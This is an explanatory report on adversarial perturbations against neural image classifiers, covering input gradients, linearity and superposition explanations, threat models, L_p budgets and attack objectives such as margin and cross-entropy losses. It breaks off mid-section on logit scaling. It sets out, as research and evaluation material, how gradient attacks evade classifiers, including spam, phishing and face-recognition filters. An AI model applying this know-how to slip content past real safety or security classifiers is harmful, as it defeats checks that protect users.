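# Adversarial perturbations against neural classifiers: objectives, iterative optimisation and threat models

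## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker finds it by optimisation, usually using the classifier's gradients. In the best-known cases, the change is too faint for people to notice, so they still see a cat in the altered photograph while the classifier outputs "truck". Researchers have also built such perturbations for speech, text and malware, but they developed most of the theory for images, where the arithmetic is easiest to follow.

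### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a colour image, each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, which are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, and writing the values in one row turns the image into a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per value. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so x has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A grey handwritten digit from the MNIST set has 28 × 28 = 784 values. Colour photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection often enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, giving 150,528 values.

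A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights θ. It takes x and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the label is "cat".

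Training uses a single number to measure how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class y. In this example, the loss is −ln 0.665 ≈ 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and it has no upper limit.

### Two gradients of one loss

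A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each variable. In training, the images stay fixed and the variables are the weights θ. The gradient ∇_θ L points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. The training algorithm repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, using many images.

An attacker keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the 3,072 values of one image x. The gradient ∇_x L has one entry for each value, and the attacker follows it to increase the loss. The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original. Lecture notes from MIT give the attacker's problem as maximising loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ, whereas training minimises the same loss over θ.

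The input gradient takes little compute. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers, and it yields ∇_x L if continued to the input. For softmax with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is p_i − 1 for the correct class and p_i for every other class. In the cat picture, the slopes are −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for truck. The input gradient is the sum of the three logits' input gradients, each multiplied by that logit's slope. The cat logit's gradient therefore has the largest weight, which is negative, and dog, the nearest rival, has a larger positive weight than truck.

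### What counts as an adversarial example

For an image x with correct label c*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, require two things of a perturbation:

argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

The perturbation δ must make the classifier output a class other than the correct one, and the size of δ must stay within a budget ε. On CIFAR-10, size usually means the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the usual budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255.

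Most papers leave two more conditions partly implicit. The values of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be an image, and the correct label must still be c*, since otherwise the classifier's new answer might be right. No formula checks the second condition. Researchers instead pick an ε small enough that, in their judgement, nobody would relabel the picture, and that judgement depends on the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, eight times the CIFAR-10 budget, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank and people read the digits easily. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a stated limit so that the classifier errs while the correct label stays the same.

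Ordinary errors occur on inputs with no perturbation δ added. One network that Salvatore and colleagues examined makes such errors on about one CIFAR-10 test image in twenty, with an accuracy of 94.78%. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack, is 0%. The two kinds of error may still be related. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for a simple synthetic dataset that relates any model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. In that setting, even a model with a very low error rate has errors close by, on average. They hoped the result would point towards an explanation for real image data, but they did not show that it holds there.

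Random noise is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested both on MNIST. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square) made a network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. At a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but classification was still correct about half the time.

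A network may also give a confident label to pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to an MNIST network, which assigned a probability above one half to some digit in 98.35% of cases. This is also a failure, but these inputs don't meet the definition of adversarial examples because they have no original image or correct digit to preserve.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker modifies inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting or altering training samples. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion because they leave the model's parameters θ unchanged. Backdoor attacks combine the two, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input.

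### Why many tiny changes add up

The gap between noise and attack already appears in the simplest classifier there is. Take a rule with one score, s = w·x + b, where a positive score means cat and a negative one means truck. Let x have 3,072 values and let every weight in w be either +0.01 or −0.01. The input gradient of s is just w. With a budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every value the full 0.0314 against the sign of its weight. Each move changes the score by only 0.000314, but all the changes point the same way:

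3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

This ignores values too close to 0 or 1 to change by the full amount. An image's score falls from 0.5 to −0.46, and its label changes from cat to truck.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each value's change instead, the perturbation has the same size in both L∞ norm and Euclidean length, but the contributions of +0.000314 and −0.000314 mostly cancel. Their mean is zero and their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017. The score of the image, originally 0.5, stays between about 0.465 and 0.535 in 95% of draws. A downward shift at least a tenth as large as the attacker's occurs less than once in fifty million draws, and the full shift of 0.96 occurs only if all 3,072 tosses match the attacker's choices.

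With n input values and weights of size m, the attacker's shift is εmn and the noise has standard deviation εm√n. Their ratio is √n, because aligned terms add in proportion to their number, while independent random terms add in proportion to its square root. The ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. In general, it is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of w. It is largest when the weights are equal in size and falls towards 1 when a few weights dominate.

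Random noise is a weak attack, and training on it does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random changes of ±0.25 in every pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples with the same maximum change per pixel. The error rate was 89.4% without the noise and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

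### Early history

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The attacks changed the words with the largest weights first. For some years people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 the designers of one detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they credited the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one.

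*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack on detectors of malicious PDFs. These detectors compute a score g(x), positive for malicious files, from counts of about a hundred keywords. The attack moves down the gradient of g while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. It only adds keywords, because removing objects can corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. An attacker who trained a stand-in detector on only 100 files did nearly as well.

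Neural networks resisted the attack for longer because their score was so flat far from the decision boundary that the gradient nearly vanished and the search stopped. This was not good evidence of robustness, since the search resumed once the objective included an extra term that drew the file towards known legitimate files.

By Biggio and Roli's account, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's class, expecting to see changed objects or backgrounds. Instead, on AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, they found a visually near-identical adversarial example for every image they tried. They could also choose which wrong class the network gave, and in one display, randomly selected photographs of unrelated things are all classified as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was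 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than two brightness steps. The group searched with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS and coined the name "adversarial examples". NIST treats the two 2013 discoveries as independent.

### The linearity explanation and its gaps

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why a network that generalises well has adversarial examples next to every image. They guessed that these examples lie in image space much as the rational numbers lie among the reals, close to every point but so improbable that a test set never contains one. This would suggest that the network computes a highly nonlinear function.

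Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. Designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier, but in a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output, as calculated above. Their main evidence was the success of a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised a linear softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. They also followed the logits of a deeper network along that direction. The logits changed in straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Linearity also explains some of the agreement between models. When the deep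 network and the linear one both erred on the same adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not account for every mistake.

The dimensional argument does not show that high dimension by itself puts every image near a boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that w·x is also a sum of n terms, so if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the score grows in proportion to the attacker's shift. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3 from 7 at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16. Adversarial perturbations still have a √n advantage over random noise.

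Some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of image whose left half is noise and whose right half is all black or all white. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so an image crosses its boundary only if the right half is changed past grey, and by then a person would change the label too. This fits a condition in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), under which a linear classifier has adversarial examples where an input is farther from the true boundary than from the learned one. On this view, the mismatch between the two boundaries causes adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin propose that a learned boundary can tilt along directions in which the data barely vary, which brings it very close to the images without reducing accuracy.

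The linearity explanation of adversarial examples depends on how linear deep networks are. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output breaks into more linear pieces along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The count alone does not settle the question, since a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. Attacks with many small steps beat the one-step attack, which Salvatore and colleagues raise as a stronger objection to the explanation. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, one step would be optimal.

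No later explanation of adversarial examples has won general acceptance. One proposal is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute them to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can alter one feature by slightly changing many that overlap with it. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, models with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only through a proxy.

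Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For the network with 0% robust accuracy, this set has an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, so almost any image lies close to it. Real photographs of the class have an effective dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but this is a correlation among networks that differ in many other ways. The set for the most robust network still had a dimension of around 250.

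## What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A network's robust accuracy always applies to one kind of attacker. The same network may withstand an attacker who can only guess at its weaknesses and fail against one who has its weights. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a threat model as a scientific requirement because, without one, a claim of robustness is often either trivial or impossible to refute. It is trivial to refute if the attacker may paint over most of the cat, and impossible if the defender may rule each successful attack out of bounds afterwards.

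### Goals

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, and a targeted attack only if it outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance. A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera needs any answer except their own name, whereas somebody posing as a particular employee needs that employee's name. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted goal is at least as hard. How much harder depends on the target. In the earlier cat picture example, the classifier is much closer to answering "dog" than "truck". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore reported separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest one.

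*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, sorts attacks on classifiers by whether the attacker aims to damage a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Evasion (NISTAML.022) violates integrity because the system keeps running but gives answers that suit the attacker. Black-box evasion has a separate code, NISTAML.025, and relies on query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and see its answers.

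### Four levels of access

Suppose an attacker wants to change the label of the cat picture. The attacker may have one of four levels of access:

- **The full model.** The attacker can compute the input gradient and learn in one backward pass how each of the 3,072 values affects the loss.
- **Output scores.** The attacker alters the image, submits it and sees the probability of cat fall from 0.665 to, say, 0.660. The alteration helped, so the attacker keeps it.
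- **The output label only.** The answer stays "cat" until it flips, so most queries reveal no progress.
- **No access.** The attacker works on a surrogate model, a stand-in open to inspection, and hopes that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access, and black-box at the other three levels. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Their white-box attacker also knows about any defence in place, which allows adaptive attacks, designed against a particular defence.

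An attacker with the full model can also compute its scores and labels, or ignore the model and attack a surrogate. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as any black-box attack under the same limits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. A seven-step gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 50.0% using the network's own gradients and to 64.2% using gradients from an independently trained copy. With gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was still 86.0%, so a developer who tested with that copy alone would have thought the network almost immune.

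Evaluators usually assume the attacker has full, or white-box, access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but they justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner call full access realistic, since an attacker can train a substitute on the target's outputs and transfer perturbations from it. A defender who relies on secret weights also risks a leak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) accepts that a defender may keep some details secret, but argues that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries.

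*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that a defender who moves after the attacker has a large advantage. If the attacker's method is already fixed, the defender can collect samples of its output and train a new model on them. Most published defences come with a stronger claim, that a finished model will withstand attacks designed by someone who has studied it.

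Deployed systems often don't show attackers even the classifier's label. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes Facebook's spam defences, in which a post must pass checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts and abnormal activity, as well as a classifier that examines its content. Thousands of rapid test queries would trip the automation check, and a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which check was responsible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can neither inspect nor easily query.

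The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning pair used 320 queries and finished on the last of 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. A lone competitor used 608 queries but finished in 12 days.

### Norms and budgets

The permitted changes are usually all perturbations up to a certain size. Three measures of size are common, and researchers call them L_p norms. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁ to δ_n, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they are:

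- L0: the number of pixels that change
- L2: √(δ₁² + … + δ_n²), the Euclidean length
- L∞: the largest |δ_i|, the biggest change to any single value

An attacker adds the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0, 0.12, 0) to a grey image of six pixels. Three pixels change, so the L0 norm is 3. The squares of the changes are 0.0009, 0.0016 and 0.0144, which sum to 0.0169, so the L2 norm is √0.0169 = 0.13. The L∞ norm is the largest change, 0.12. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if its red, green and blue values all change. If the three non-zero entries belonged to a single colour pixel, the L0 norm would be 1 and the other two norms would stay the same.

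Each norm allows a different kind of change. An L0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, such as from black to white, but the rest must stay the same. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little. An L2 limit lets the attacker choose between a few large changes and many small ones.

The usual budgets are as follows, with ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels:

| Images | Norm | Budget ε | Largest Euclidean length within the budget |
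|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the L∞ budgets, the last column is ε√n because the longest permitted perturbation changes all n values by ε. The two CIFAR-10 budgets overlap, but each allows perturbations that the other forbids. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by half the brightness range, which is sixteen times the L∞ budget. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, each can move by only 2.3 brightness steps out of 255.

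Some budgets are too large for any classifier to withstand. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can move every pixel to 0.5 and turn any image into the same uniform grey image. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, and they take this as evidence that that paper's one-step attack was too weak.

Results at one perturbation budget may not hold at another. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that value. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends plotting robustness against perturbation size. Of the 22 recent conference papers it examined, 12 gave results for only one budget.

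### The argument for norm balls

The images x + δ whose perturbation has a norm of at most ε form an L_p ball around x. The case for testing classifiers on such balls has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the norm of δ is at most ε, then x + δ looks the same as x.
2. If two images look the same, they have the same correct label.
3. Therefore, if the classifier labels x correctly and gives x + δ a different label, it has made an error.

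Researchers have a correct label for x but not for the many altered versions that an attack might produce, and asking people to label each one would be slow and expensive. If the argument's premises hold, the label of x is correct for every input in the ball, so a computer can score every attack without further human labelling.

Inferring that two images have the same label because they look the same is the safer step. It has exceptions, because a series of images, each indistinguishable from the next, can lead from a 3 to a 5, and the correct label must change somewhere along the way. This matters only for images that are already close to ambiguous. The meaning of "looks the same" is less clear because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, it depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

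A perturbation with a small norm leaves an image looking the same only if ε is small enough, and on MNIST the usual budget is too large to guarantee this. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small perturbations that change which digit an image shows. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a similar image of another digit, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and then altered the original to look more like that image while staying within the budget. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label.

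When a program altered images of digits within an L∞ budget of 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21% of them. At 0.4, the figure was 37%, or 88% when one of the researchers edited the digits by hand. Under the L0 norm, the program changed the digit in 55 of 100 images, altering about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in those 55. The program's figures are minimums, since hand editing succeeded much more often at the same L∞ budget.

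Even a defence with a mathematical guarantee can fail on these images. One defence was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original labels for 96% but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier's answer will stay the same, and for these images the answer should have changed.

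Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, and they found that training for robustness makes it worse. On the images whose digit had changed at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The sample was small, but across a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the budget grew.

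The usual budgets for colour photographs are probably safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class. They also cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Both changes are at least three times the usual budget for their dataset, though this doesn't rule out label changes within the usual budgets.

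### Harmless changes with large norms

The argument covers only perturbations inside the ball. Perturbations with large norms often leave an image looking the same too, so the ball doesn't contain everything an attacker could do without a visible change. Take a digit 1 drawn as a white bar three pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels on its left edge turn black and 20 on its right turn white. This perturbation has an L0 norm of 40, an L2 norm of √40 ≈ 6.3 and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, but anyone would still read the digit as a 1. The shift changes more pixels than the 26 that were enough, on average, to turn one digit into another.

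Small rotations affect the norms in the same way. These changes matter in practice because ordinary shifts and rotations also make image classifiers fail, as *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes. A larger ε does not solve the problem, because a ball big enough to contain the shifted 1 also contains images of other digits, and a classifier that gave one answer throughout the ball would misclassify those.

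A better measure of distance might help, but a perfect one is out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, a program could classify any image by finding the nearest example. Constructing the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

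### Whether real attackers accept such limits

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would need to keep their changes invisible. They distinguished five sets of limits and looked for a plausible attack under each:

- **Indistinguishable change.** Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from a given original. They found no convincing example.
- **Same content.** Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally must get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping.
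- **Nothing suspicious.** A banned visitor may wear any disguise that a guard would take for a normal face.
- **A required payload.** Spam must carry its advertisement and malware must still work, but their makers can write them from scratch.
- **No limit.** A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition lock anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reviews the examples that researchers had used to motivate work on small perturbations. The best known is a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Making such a sign takes skill, and it may not fool the car's actual classifier. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no machine learning and doesn't depend on fooling the classifier. Another example is a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The image might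 then go to a human reviewer, who would read the plate correctly.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how a defence performs when the attacker has looser limits, using the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. That network had kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack in its original evaluation. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit easy to read. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, with no access to the network's weights. When they changed only the background pixels, but by any amount, accuracy fell to 0%.

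Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector that looks for phishing in screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, among pages imitating 40 popular targets, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial. The most common tricks were altered company names, blurred logos and cropping. The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, though they could not rule it out. Their method was also likely to miss the most successful optimised attacks, because a page that the detector confidently passed as safe would not have been marked uncertain, and the reviewers might not have noticed a faint perturbation.

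Other records contain similarly crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues found that simple, unoptimised image changes also disturb deployed moderation classifiers. Most research, however, has not tested real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only 20% experimented on real systems, while 63% used image data.

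### The norm ball as a minimum requirement

Researchers can defend the norm ball as a test without claiming that attackers stay inside it. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, describes robustness to small L_p perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. An attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails under any wider limit that includes it. The test is also easy to state and repeat, and a computer can score it. Gilmer and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original fast-gradient work, explain that the earlier authors meant the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would generalise. But by 2018 the best defences trained directly on the metric and gave little protection against other changes. Progress has been slow even on the toy problem, according to *Position* (2025), which partly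 blames careless evaluations.

The reply works well for the question of whether a classifier sees images as people do, since one that changes its answer when nothing visible has changed plainly doesn't. It works less well as security advice, because robustness inside the ball can reduce accuracy elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues defended misclassifies 12.7% of ordinary test images, against 4.8% for the same kind of network with normal training. An attacker who submits unmodified images until one is misclassified will do better against the defended network. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees with the emphasis on ordinary errors. He argues that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models, and gradient attacks produce errors on demand.

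Which network is better then depends on how often attackers appear. Let q be the share of images that come from white-box attackers with a budget of 8/255. The defended network is right on 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of those from a 20-step attack. Assume, in favour of the defence, that the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong. The defended network makes fewer errors overall if

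87.3(1 − q) + 45.8q > 95.2(1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 0.15. For another defence, Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the threshold is 7.1%. Both figures count all errors as equally costly and assume that the attackers stay inside the ball.

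## Objective functions for targeted and untargeted attacks

The threat model defines what counts as a successful attack on the cat picture. The search also needs a number that indicates whether each small change has moved the image closer to an error. The attack's objective is the function that computes this number. With a poor objective, an attack can miss errors that lie well within the perturbation budget.

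### Success as a condition on the logits

For an image of class y, an untargeted attack succeeds when some other class has a higher logit than y:

max_{i≠y} z_i > z_y

A targeted attack succeeds only when the chosen class t has a higher logit than every other class:

z_t > max_{i≠t} z_i

Suppose a network with four classes gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is correct and the attacker's target is the third. An untargeted attacker can succeed by closing the gap of 2 between the first and second logits, while a targeted attacker has to raise the third logit above both.

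Attackers cannot use gradients to optimise these conditions directly. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a tiny change to one pixel may change the logits to (4.99, 3.01, 1, 0) but leave the score at 0. The score is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so its gradient gives the attacker no direction. Attackers therefore use a substitute loss, which varies gradually with the logits and should improve as the classifier gets closer to an error. Many papers call it a surrogate loss, though it is unrelated to surrogate models.

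### Three formulations

Attackers combine the loss with the size of the perturbation in three ways, always keeping the values of x + δ between 0 and 1:

- Fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the success condition.
- Penalty: minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where c is a positive constant and f is at most zero exactly when the attack succeeds.

A fixed-budget attack tests whether it can succeed at one ε, while a minimum-norm attack finds a distance for each image, which shows whether the attack would have succeeded at any given ε. Ordinary optimisers handle the minimum-norm attack's success condition badly because the label is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, so Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a penalty weighted by a constant c. They state that for some value of c both problems have the same solution.

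The linear cat-or-truck classifier from the start of the report shows what c does. Its 3,072 weights of ±0.01 have a Euclidean length of 0.554, and the image's score is 0.5. Moving the image a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the score by 0.554r, so the boundary is 0.5/0.554 ≈ 0.90 away. With the positive part of the score as f, the attacker minimises

r + c·max(0.5 − 0.554r, 0)

Each unit of distance adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 0.554c from it. If c is below 1/0.554 ≈ 1.8, the minimum is at r = 0, which leaves the image unchanged. If c is above 1.8, the minimum is at r = 0.90, the smallest perturbation that works. In a deep network, the slope of f changes during the search, so a value of c that suits the start may not suit the end. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore tries many values of c.

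### Cross-entropy in both directions

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is an obvious candidate for a substitute objective. An untargeted attacker raises −ln p_y, the loss for the correct class, and a targeted attacker lowers −ln p_t, the loss for the target class. Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1, 0), the first class is correct and the third is the target. The probabilities are then 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, and the loss is about 0.149 for the correct class and 4.149 for the target.

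The untargeted attacker pushes the four logits along the gradient of the loss, (−0.138, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006). The targeted attacker pushes them along (−0.862, −0.117, 0.984, −0.006), which raises the target's logit and lowers all the others, especially that of the highest-scoring class.

The cross-entropy loss does not always show whether the predicted label is wrong. Suppose the budget allows two perturbations of an image whose correct class is the first. One gives the logits (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with a loss of 1.31 and a correct label. The other gives (1, 1.1, −5, −5), with a loss of 0.75 and a wrong label. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the error. With four classes, a loss above ln 4 ≈ 1.39 guarantees an error and one below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 rules it out, but between these values either is possible.

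Maximising cross-entropy can miss a successful attack even in a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives an example in which the perturbation of length 0.8 with the highest cross-entropy leaves the predicted label correct, while another of the same length changes it.

### The logit margin

The margin loss compares only the correct class and its strongest rival:

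max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The untargeted margin, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, where y is the true class, is 3 − 5 = −2 in the running example. It is positive exactly when an untargeted attack has succeeded, so it ranks the two perturbations above correctly, at −0.1 and +0.1. The targeted version, for target class t, is z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i, which is 1 − 5 = −4 here. Carlini and Wagner reverse its sign and replace negative values with zero. Once the target class has the largest logit, their search can improve the objective only by shrinking the perturbation.

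Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the margin loss equals the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, plus the logarithm of the highest probability among the wrong classes. In the example, 0.149 − 2.149 = −2. A step on the margin loss therefore combines an untargeted step away from the correct class with a targeted step towards the wrong class that is currently most probable.

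*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well on most networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a larger comparison, covering 43 defended networks. It used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns the image to the permitted region after each one. With the best common settings, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under cross-entropy and 50.4% under the margin loss. Three networks account for about three-quarters of that gap. On one of them, accuracy under attack was 85.7% with cross-entropy and 0.5% with the margin loss.

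### When large logits erase the gradient

One cause of such failures is the scale of the logits. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 100 changes the example's logits to (500, 300, 100, 0). Every image keeps its predicted label, so the same adversarial examples exist. But the second class now has a probability of about e^−200, or 10^−87, and the usual 32-bit number format cannot represent positive values below about 10^−45, so the computer stores zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, and the cross-entropy and every entry of its gradient are 0.

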